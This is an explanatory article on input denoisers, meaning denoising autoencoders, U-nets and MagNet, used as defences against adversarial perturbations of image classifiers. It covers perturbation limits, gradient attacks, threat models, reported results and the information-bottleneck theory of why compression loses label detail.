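# Denoising autoencoders and U-net denoisers as defences against adversarial perturbations

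## What is an input denoiser meant to defend against?

An input denoiser is a neural network that alters an image before a second network, the target classifier, labels it. It is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker chooses so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Two common designs are the denoising autoencoder, which passes the image through a narrow middle layer, and the U-net denoiser, which adds connections that carry fine detail around that layer. Adversarial noise is harder to deal with than the sensor or transmission noise that ordinary denoising handles, because the attacker computes it from the classifier itself.

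According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a way to compute them for neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. Changing each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 made the classifier GoogLeNet relabel the panda a gibbon with high confidence. A change of 0.007 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, once GoogLeNet has rescaled it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), near-imperceptible changes also lowered the accuracy of two newer systems, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, which are openly available models that answer questions about pictures.

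### How large a perturbation may be

An 8-bit colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Many papers divide these by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Write x for the clean image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. The most common limit caps the change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 4/255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, and can change every other value in the image by up to 4 at the same time. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The public benchmark RobustBench allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow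 and Bengio (2016) compared attacks at limits from 2/255 to 128/255, then kept the rest of their experiments to 16/255 or less, where they judged that people would notice only slight noise, if anything. Limits on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are much higher, often up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, because each pixel is roughly either ink or blank and people can still read the digit after such changes. Some papers write 4 to mean 4/255.

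Another common limit restricts the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

A limit on Euclidean length lets the attacker choose between a large change in a few places and a tiny change everywhere. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a 0-to-1 scale, a limit of 1 allows the attacker to move one value across its full range, or to move all of them by about 0.0026, less than a single 8-bit step. A perturbation that moves every value by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6.1.

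Both limits rest on the assumption that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep each pixel within 4/255 of its original value. They argue that the limits are still useful because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

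### How an attacker finds one

A classifier's loss J(x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label y a lower probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows the direction in which to move each value to push the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method on this:

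x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient and discards its magnitude. Values with gradients of +0.0003 and +2 both go up by ε, while any value with a negative gradient goes down by ε. The method needs one gradient computation and changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

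Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. For an ImageNet picture with ε = 4/255, the shift is about 2,360 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out: if all the weights have similar magnitudes, their typical effect is around εm√n, or 6 times m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and the success of their one-step attack supports this argument. A denoiser must therefore remove noise that is aligned with the classifier's sensitivities, and the size of the pixel changes is a poor guide to the harm they do.

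Stronger attacks repeat the step. The iterated fast gradient sign method of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every value back into the permitted range. They used steps of one 8-bit unit, with five steps for a limit of 4 and twenty for a limit of 16. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent. Almost the only difference is that it starts from a random point within the limit. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest permitted one.

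Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step method halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, at a limit of only 2/255, and that the iterated method did more damage at every limit below 48/255. Mądry and colleagues then tested whether projected gradient descent was missing much stronger perturbations. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the search could have missed a rare, much worse perturbation. Projected gradient descent has nonetheless remained the standard reference attack for per-pixel limits, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still presents it as such.

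### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Let f be the target classifier and D the denoiser. The defended system is

f(D(x))

so that every image, attacked or not, goes through D first. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, set out what makes this attractive. The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. Generating fresh attacks at every training step typically multiplies the cost by 10 to 30, and the resulting robustness sits in the weights of that one classifier, so the owner of a second classifier has to pay again. A denoiser leaves f as it was. Its output is an ordinary image in the same format as its input, and so, at least in principle, one denoiser can serve several classifiers. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen had the same convenience in mind with *MagNet*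 (2017), an early defence that requires no modification of the target classifier.

Both denoiser designs consist of an encoder followed by a decoder, usually with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across its input, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. A high value in the map marks a place where the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The resolution of a feature map is its width and height, and the number of maps in a layer is its number of channels; a colour image has three channels. The encoder lowers the resolution in steps, often adding channels, and the decoder raises it again until the output is the same size as the original image.

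The denoiser that Li and colleagues built for MNIST takes a 28 × 28 greyscale image, or 784 numbers. The first encoder block applies 32 filters and keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which leaves 32 feature maps of 14 × 14. The next block does the same and leaves 32 maps of 7 × 7. Two decoder blocks each double the width and height, which restores the 28 × 28 size, and a last layer merges the maps into an image. Each 7 × 7 map has only a sixteenth as many positions as the input, but the 32 maps together hold 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the input. Whether a layer is a bottleneck, meaning that it holds fewer numbers than the input, therefore depends on its number of channels (feature maps) as well as its resolution.

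### What the attacker knows

The defended system f(D(x)) is a single neural network, so an attacker who has both the classifier f and the denoiser D can compute the gradient of J through both, exactly as for an undefended model. An attacker who has only f computes a gradient that leaves out the denoiser. The same denoiser can therefore look strong or weak depending on which attacker the test assumes, and a result means little unless its author states that assumption. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that success rates for attacks on robots are not comparable across different threat models, which are sets of assumptions about the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge.

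| Attack | Knowledge of the classifier f | Knowledge of the denoiser D | How the attacker proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Complete | None; unaware that D exists | Follows the gradient of f alone |
| Black-box | None | None | Queries the defended system, or attacks a different model and reuses the images |
| Grey-box | Partial or complete | Partial, for example the design but not the weights | Trains a stand-in for whatever is missing |
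| White-box | Complete | Complete | Follows the gradient of f(D(x)) |

Black-box attacks work because adversarial examples transfer: an image that makes one classifier err often makes another err too, even one with a different architecture and different training data. The term "black-box" covers attackers of quite different strength. Li and colleagues let the attacker query the defended system and train a substitute model on its outputs, whereas others compute the attack on an unrelated classifier. "Grey-box" is looser still, and NIST uses it for everything between black-box and white-box. A precise definition that also fits denoisers comes from the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which applies it to networks that detect attacks: the attacker knows the classifier and the detection scheme, but not the detector's parameters.

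The term "white-box" needs particular care in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the U-net denoiser as a defence and compared it with a denoising autoencoder. Liao and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker computes it on the target classifier, or on a group of models that includes that classifier, without using the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term, but keep the label "white" in their tables. Li and colleagues complain that many papers claim white-box results but report only oblivious ones.

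Researchers disagree about how much the weaker tests are worth. Liao and colleagues reasoned that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable because attackers seldom get hold of the target model in practice. NIST likewise describes black-box attacks as the most practical. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They regard surviving an oblivious attack as the bare minimum, with no bearing on whether a defence will last. An oblivious attacker is unusual in having every weight of the classifier but not knowing that a denoiser stands in front of it. A company could face such an attacker if it downloaded a public classifier and added a private denoiser, but only until someone found out about the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues' position is stronger where security is the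 aim. An oblivious test can still help to compare how much of a fixed perturbation two denoisers neutralise.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A defended system's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack, and this figure is meaningful only when stated with the name of the attack and the limit on the perturbation's size.

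A useless denoiser can score well on either figure alone. If D replaced every picture with the same grey square, no perturbation could change the classifier's answer, but that answer would be right only about once in a thousand times on ImageNet. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would preserve clean accuracy but leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. On RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of white-box and black-box attacks.

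A measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who devised AutoAttack, ran it on 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points for eight of them. It is therefore good practice to report several attacks side by side. Reznik and colleagues do this by listing each classifier's clean accuracy next to its accuracy under 100-step projected gradient descent and under AutoAttack, with the same 1,000 images throughout and both attacks at 4/255.

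Whether a gain in accuracy under attack justifies a loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If a denoiser lowers clean accuracy by 2 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 60 points, and one image in a thousand is adversarial, then across all images the loss is about 2 points and the gain is 0.06 points. The denoiser is therefore worth using only if a mistake on an adversarial image does more than about 33 times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one.

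## How does a denoising autoencoder learn to remove adversarial noise?

A denoising autoencoder learns from pairs of images, one corrupted and one clean. The noise it can later remove depends largely on how its designers corrupted the training images. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) used the method to find good starting weights for deep classifiers, which were hard to train at the time, rather than to defend against attacks. They trained networks to denoise so that the networks would learn the regularities in their data, and stated that they were not trying to build a competitive image denoiser.

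### Corrupt, encode, decode, compare

Each training step in their method has four parts:

1. Pick a fixed share of the pixels in a clean image x at random and set them to zero. The result is the corrupted image x̃.
2. Encode it as y = s(Wx̃ + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets and s squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Decode y into an image z = s(W′y + b′), with a second set of weights and offsets.
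4. Measure how far z is from the clean image x, and adjust all the weights and offsets to reduce that distance.

Vincent and colleagues measured the distance between the clean image x and the reconstruction z with cross-entropy, which treats each pixel value as the probability that the pixel is on. They called squared error, ‖x − z‖², the traditional alternative, and several later defences use it.

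The last step compares the output with x, which the network never receives. An ordinary autoencoder has to reproduce its own input and can do so by copying if its middle layer is large enough, so designers usually make that layer narrow. In a denoising autoencoder, copying leaves the corruption in place and scores badly, so Vincent and colleagues concluded that the middle layer no longer had to be smaller than the input.

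Researchers also explain denoising geometrically. Random pixel values almost never look like a handwritten digit, so images of digits occupy a very small part of the space of all possible images. Researchers picture this part as a thin, curved sheet and call it a manifold. Corruption usually moves an image off the sheet, and the network learns to move it back, with larger steps for images further away.

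### The best output is an average

Under squared error, the ideal result of training has an exact description. Many different clean images could have produced the same corrupted image x̃, and the network has to answer with a single output r. Let m be the average of those clean images, each weighted by its probability given x̃. The expected loss then splits into two terms:

E[‖x − r‖² | x̃] = E[‖x − m‖² | x̃] + ‖m − r‖²

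The first term does not depend on r, and the second is zero only when r = m. The best output is therefore the average clean image given the corrupted one, D\*(x̃) = E[x | x̃]. If a pixel is 1 in 30% of the plausible clean images and 0 in the rest, the best output for it is 0.3, a grey that appears in none of those images.

For Gaussian noise, which adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to every pixel, this average has a simple formula. Let p be the probability density of noisy images, q the density of clean ones and g the density of the noise. A noisy image is a clean image plus noise, so

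p(x̃) = ∫ q(x) g(x̃ − x) dx

Differentiating g with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². This gives

∇p(x̃) = ∫ q(x) g(x̃ − x) (x − x̃)/σ² dx

Dividing both sides by p(x̃) turns q(x) g(x̃ − x) into the probability of each clean image given x̃. The right-hand side becomes (E[x | x̃] − x̃)/σ² and the left-hand side becomes ∇log p(x̃), so

D\*(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇log p(x̃)

Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), the name goes back to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa published the same result independently in 1961.

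The gradient ∇log p points in the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest, so the ideal denoiser moves each image towards more likely ones. Suppose an image is a single pixel, its clean value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and σ is 0.3. If the noisy value is 0.7, a clean value of 1 is about nine times as likely as 0, and the ideal denoiser outputs 0.90. A noisy value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, because both clean values are equally likely.

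Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a similar formula that contains the density of clean images. It holds only as σ approaches zero. At any larger noise level the density in the formula is a blurred version of the clean one, and the average takes in a wider neighbourhood of images. They also showed that, for small σ, training with noise is nearly the same as minimising

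E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r(x)/∂x‖² ]

where r(x) is now the network's output for a clean image x. The first term rewards accurate copies of clean images. The second penalises any change in the output when the input changes. The two conflict only in directions along which clean images really do differ, such as the slant of a handwritten 7. In all other directions the network can cheaply ignore changes, and it will shrink an adversarial perturbation that happens to point that way.

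### Adversarial noise breaks the assumption

The weights in the average come from g(x̃ − x), which assumes that the noise is independent of the image. A fast gradient sign perturbation depends on the image, its label and all the parameters of the target classifier. Under squared error, the ideal output for an attacked image x′ is still an average of clean images, but each clean image's weight should reflect how likely this attack on this classifier was to turn it into x′. The ideal output therefore changes if the attacker switches methods or the owner retrains the classifier.

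Adversarial noise is also concentrated along one direction, while random noise is spread over many. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit has a typical Euclidean length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but it moves the image by only about 0.1 along any direction chosen beforehand. A fast gradient sign perturbation with ε = 0.1 has the same length, but all of it lies along the direction the attacker chose. The random noise used to train a denoiser will almost never move an image that far in that direction.

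It may still remove the perturbation, because the correction σ² ∇log p(x̃) depends only on the perturbed image, not on how it was produced. If the attacker has pushed the image into a region where images are improbable, the correction moves it back towards more probable ones. If the attacker has pushed it towards a different plausible image, the denoiser may move it further in that direction. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who raises a blank pixel from 0 to 0.6 gets an output of 0.75, because under the assumed noise a fall from 1 to 0.6 is more likely than a rise from 0 to 0.6. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019) add in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that the learned directions may be wrong far from the manifold, since training rarely samples images there. The theory therefore doesn't settle how well training on random noise works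 against attacks, so researchers had to test it by experiment.

### Training on stored adversarial examples

The obvious way to match the training noise to the attack is to attack the classifier in advance and train the autoencoder on pairs of attacked and clean images. Gu and Rigazio (2014) ran an early test of this on MNIST in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their autoencoder had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, so it compressed each digit to 128 numbers, about a sixth of its original size. Gu and Rigazio also trained it to reproduce clean digits so that it would leave unattacked images unchanged.

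They tested it with four classifiers: two plain networks with two hidden layers each (N100-100-10 and N200-200-10), an autoencoder-based classifier (AE400-10) and a convolutional network (ConvNet). Their attack searched for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length that still produced a wrong label, and they tuned it until the classifier mislabelled at least 99% of the attacked images. They trained the autoencoders on attacked training images and measured errors on attacked test images. All the attacks were oblivious.

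| Attacked classifier | Error without an autoencoder | Trained on attacks on the same classifier | Trained on attacks on another classifier | Trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 99.9% | 2.3% | 2.3–5.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| N200-200-10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.2–5.4% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| AE400-10 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 3.5–9.2% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
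| ConvNet | 100% | 2.6% | 7.6–8.3% | 9.1% | 15.3% |

When the training attacks came from the same classifier, the autoencoder cut the error on adversarial digits from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%, close to the classifiers' ordinary error on clean digits. It raised the error on clean digits by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, for example from 0.9% to 1.1% for the ConvNet.

Gu and Rigazio found that an autoencoder trained on attacks on one classifier also worked against attacks on another, leaving only 9.2% errors even in the worst pairing. They concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure that is easy to exploit. This needs slight qualification, because part of what the autoencoder learned was evidently specific to the type of classifier, as one would expect if the ideal output depends on the attack. The two plain networks were nearly interchangeable as sources of training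 attacks, whereas switching between the ConvNet and any of the other three classifiers roughly doubled or tripled the errors.

These early results come from an easy setting, because handwritten digits vary much less than photographs and the attacker did not know about the autoencoder. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller perturbations than those that fooled the classifier alone.

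### Training on random noise

Random noise is much easier to produce than adversarial examples, and a denoiser trained on it does not depend on any particular attack or classifier. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders left errors of 4.9% to 11.5%. These are two to four times the errors of autoencoders trained on attacks on the same classifier, though Gu and Rigazio described the results as almost as good as training on real adversarial noise. A fairer comparison is with autoencoders trained on attacks on a different classifier, because a defender can't count on knowing the attack in advance. The random-noise autoencoders did about as well as the worst of these, with errors of 5.0% against 5.2% for N100-100-10 and 9.1% against 8.3% for the ConvNet.

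The learned part of the defence mattered. Gu and Rigazio also tried blurring the attacked images without an autoencoder. A small blur still left errors between 43.5% and 68.3%, and a larger one reduced the ConvNet's error to 43.8% but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Too much training noise also did harm, as the last column of the table shows. This fits the theory, because a larger σ makes the denoiser average over a wider range of possible digits.

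The kind of noise used in training matters as much as the amount. Chow and colleagues trained one denoiser on Gaussian noise and another on salt-and-pepper noise, which alters a random tenth of the pixels, and tested both on the same attacks. On MNIST, the Gaussian denoiser restored the correct label for 73% of attacked images on average and the salt-and-pepper denoiser for 38%. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, with 39% for Gaussian and 66% for salt-and-pepper. Results also varied widely between attacks. Against one attack that changed many MNIST pixels by a moderate amount, the Gaussian denoiser repaired 99% of the images and the salt-and-pepper denoiser 2%. Against another that changed about 3% of the pixels by a large amount, much like salt-and-pepper noise, the Gaussian denoiser repaired 28% and the salt-and-pepper denoiser 63%.

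The CIFAR-10 reversal may be due to the strength of the training noise rather than its type. Chow and colleagues used Gaussian noise of only 0.01 there, compared with 0.3 on MNIST, and several of the attacks changed pixels by more than 0.01. A denoiser trained on such weak noise needs to alter its input only slightly. Accuracy on clean images was 93.0% with the Gaussian denoiser, close to the unprotected classifier's 94.8%, but 88.4% with the salt-and-pepper denoiser. The salt-and-pepper denoiser, which was trained on stronger noise, repaired more attacked images but damaged more clean ones. Only 100 images per dataset were attacked, so small differences between results mean little, but the large ones support Chow and colleagues' conclusion that no single denoiser works against every attack.

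Designers can also train an autoencoder on both randomly corrupted and adversarial images. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, trained an MNIST autoencoder with a middle layer of 16 numbers, first for 30 passes through randomly corrupted images and then for two passes through adversarial ones. Accuracy rose from 23% to 84% under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, and from 20% to 65% under projected gradient descent at limits of 0.1 and 0.3. Clean accuracy fell from 98% to 95%. Goel did not report results for each stage of training separately, so it is unclear how much the adversarial examples contributed.

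The main advantage of denoisers is still that they don't depend on the attack. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) applies one to a network that identifies the modulation of radio signals, which is how they encode data. It reports better clean and robust accuracy for the denoiser than for adversarial training on projected gradient descent, with a lead that grows as the attacks get stronger.

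### Training on clean images alone

An autoencoder can also be trained to reproduce clean images with no corruption added. The hope is that a network trained only on clean images will be unable to reproduce adversarial noise. For this to work, its design must prevent it from simply copying its input.

In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple autoencoder that had neither a bottleneck nor training noise to discourage copying. They trained it on clean photographs of vehicles and placed it in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects. The encoder turned each 400 × 400 colour image (480,000 numbers) into 32 feature maps of 200 × 200 (1,280,000 numbers). A patterned perturbation reduced YOLOv5's score for finding objects from 0.289 to 0.164, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder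 raised it only to 0.170. The autoencoder slightly lowered a stricter version of the score, which requires precise outlines. This was a comparatively easy test, because the perturbation was a general-purpose texture that was not computed from YOLOv5's gradients.

*MagNet*, the 2017 defence by Meng and Chen, used only clean images on MNIST and got much better results. Its autoencoder reduced the resolution from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 and kept three feature maps, so the middle layer held 588 numbers, three quarters of the input's 784. Meng and Chen also added a slight penalty on large weights. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder had no bottleneck, since each hidden layer had three feature maps at the full 32 × 32 resolution, as many numbers as the input image. They trained it with Gaussian noise of 0.025. Vincent and colleagues had described this trade, in which corrupting the input replaces the bottleneck.

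### Rejecting images as well as repairing them

*MagNet* first runs an image through one or more detectors, which can reject it outright. Images they accept go to the reformer, an autoencoder that passes its output to the target classifier, as in the defences above. *MagNet* uses both because the reformer can pull a slightly perturbed image back to the manifold, but an image far from the manifold may have no obvious clean counterpart.

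One kind of detector measures how much an autoencoder changes the image, ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. Clean images should change very little, so a large difference suggests an attack. The other kind runs the target classifier on both x and ae(x) and compares the class probabilities. It can detect a perturbation that is too small to stand out in the pixels but large enough to change the classifier's output. Meng and Chen used two detectors of the first kind on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used one of the first kind and two of the second.

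The rejection thresholds were set using clean images only, to limit the share of clean images that each detector may reject. On MNIST the limit was 0.1% per detector, and clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5% for the first kind of detector and 1% for each of the two detectors of the second kind, and clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake, so rejections could explain up to about 2.5 of the 3.8 points lost on CIFAR-10. The reformer's changes to clean images would account for the rest.

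Meng and Chen score attacked images more generously, counting a decision as correct if the classifier gives the right label or a detector rejects the image. Their figures are therefore not robust accuracy in the usual sense, and readers cannot compare them directly with Gu and Rigazio's. The table gives the main results for oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Correct without MagNet | Correct or rejected with MagNet |
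|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.025 per value | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.010 per value | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.025 per value | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterated gradient | Euclidean length 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterated gradient | Euclidean length 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | None; keeps Euclidean length small | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | None; keeps the largest change small | 0.0% | 83.0% |
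| Carlini and Wagner | None; changes few pixels | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, the strongest that Meng and Chen knew of, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. For the iterated attacks, the score rose as the perturbation got larger. This makes sense if the detectors catch large perturbations more easily, though it would be odd in a system that only repaired images. Meng and Chen saw the same effect when they varied how confidently wrong the Carlini and Wagner attack made the classifier. The reformer handled most of the low-confidence examples and the detectors most of the high-confidence ones. The combined score dipped in between, where neither was at its best, but stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10 throughout.

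On MNIST, MagNet achieved at least 99% accuracy against nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% against the other, a Carlini and Wagner attack that changes few pixels. Some of these tests were very mild. The fast gradient sign attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.01, while researchers often allow 0.3 on this dataset, and the unprotected classifier still got 96.8% and 91.1% of the images right. The Carlini and Wagner results are better evidence because that attack reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero.

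Meng and Chen also tested a grey-box attacker, who knows how they built and trained the defence but not which set of weights is in use. They trained eight reformers together on CIFAR-10, with a loss term that rewarded them for producing different outputs, and picked one at random at test time. They removed the detectors, so accuracy counts only correctly labelled images. Accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1% when the attacker had prepared the images against a different reformer from the one in use, and 0.1% or less when the attacker had guessed the right one. Overall accuracy was about 81%, as one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

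## Why does a bottleneck lose detail that the classifier needs?

A bottleneck makes the decoder rebuild an image from a code with fewer numbers than the image contains. Training with a loss that compares pixels tends to preserve whatever changes the pixels most. The detail that distinguishes one class from another can be faint, so a narrow code may leave it out. On handwritten digits, Gu and Rigazio's 128-number code barely reduced clean accuracy, but on ImageNet, the denoising autoencoder that Liao and colleagues tested reduced it by 18 points.

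### Processing cannot add information about the label

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount that settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For an image X and its label Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of image and label. If images reveal nothing about labels, then p(x, y) = p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If the ten digits are equally common and every image shows clearly which digit it is, the mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An uncompressed MNIST image takes up 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, so almost nothing in it concerns the label.

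Let X′ be the image that enters the denoiser, Z the code in its middle layer and X̂ its output. The encoder receives only X′ and the decoder receives only Z. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that

I(Y;X̂) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X′)

Each stage can lose information about the label, and none can add any. The chain starts from X′ because an attacker who uses the true label may leave traces of that label in the image. Liao and colleagues mention that this effect, called label leaking, occurs in fast gradient sign attacks.

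A denoiser can still raise accuracy, because the target classifier makes poor use of the information in its input. For example, GoogLeNet labels the altered panda image a gibbon, though people still see a panda. The denoiser has to put the remaining evidence into a form that the classifier classifies correctly, and no decoder can recover evidence that the code has lost.

### Keeping what predicts the label

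Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a rule for choosing what a code should keep:

minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The code should contain as little information as possible about the input X and as much as possible about the label Y, and β sets how much weight the second goal gets relative to the first. At β = 0, the best code sends every input to the same point. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed. In speech, for example, a transcript takes up far fewer bits than a recording but preserves every word. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes an equivalent form, which fixes a minimum amount of label information and then compresses as far as possible.

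Tishby and colleagues offered this as an alternative to rate-distortion theory, in which the designer first chooses a measure of error and then looks for the shortest code that keeps the error within a limit. The squared difference between pixels is one such measure. They objected that an arbitrary measure of error amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. Under their own rule, the cost of giving image x the code z turns out to be

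Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y|z) ]

with the sum over labels y. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities given the image and those given only the code. Two photographs of pandas can share a code at no cost, even if no pixel matches, as long as both are clearly pandas. Squared error makes that merger expensive. It makes it cheap to merge a wolf and a husky in the same pose against the same snow.

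Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how far the aims of reconstruction and classification diverge on TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When they projected the images onto the directions in which pixel values vary most, which together explained 90% of the variance, test accuracy was 45%. With the directions of least variance, which explained only 20%, accuracy rose to 55%, even though the projected images look much worse as reconstructions. The two sets of directions overlap, since their shares of the variance add up to more than 100%.

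Training on corrupted images does not necessarily make the bottleneck keep the detail that the classifier needs. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise does not bring the aims of reconstruction and classification closer together. Masking parts of the image can, though the benefit varies with the mask's shape and size and with the dataset.

### Four numbers and a narrow code

A linear example shows what a narrow middle layer does to an attack. Suppose each input consists of four independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the label is the sign of the third. A linear autoencoder with k numbers in its middle layer is trained to reproduce its inputs with minimal squared error. As *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) explains, such a network retains the k directions of largest variance, which here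 are the first k coordinates. It replaces the others with their mean, zero.

The target classifier uses only the sign of the third number. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.5 and pushes the third towards the wrong sign.

| Numbers in the code | Share of variance retained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 62% |
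| 4 | 100% | 100% | 62% |

An autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck removes every attack on the third coordinate, but it also removes the label. The classifier receives zero every time and can do no better than guessing, even though the reconstruction retains 91% of the variance. A three-number bottleneck keeps the label but leaves the attack unchanged, so the attack succeeds whenever the third coordinate is within 0.5 of zero, which happens 38% of the time. No bottleneck width can remove the attack and keep the label, because both lie along the same direction.

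Better processing after the code would help only a little. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker always moves the third number by exactly 0.5. An observed value of −0.2 could then have come from a clean value of 0.3 or −0.7. Of these, 0.3 is more likely because it is closer to the mean, so the best guess is a positive label. Reasoning this way about every input raises accuracy from 62% to 70%, but an attacker who varied the size of the push could undo some of the gain.

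A bottleneck helps if the classifier responds to a faint direction that has nothing to do with the label. For example, a worse classifier might use the sign of the sum of the third and fourth numbers. Without a denoiser, it is right on 85% of clean inputs and 37% of attacked ones, because the attacker can change both numbers. A three-number code sets the fourth number to zero, which raises accuracy to 100% on clean inputs and 62% on attacked ones. Defences that rely on a narrow layer work only if adversarial perturbations lie along directions that, like the fourth number, are unrelated to the label. Balestriero and LeCun's results suggest that many faint directions in photographs carry information about the label, as the third number does.

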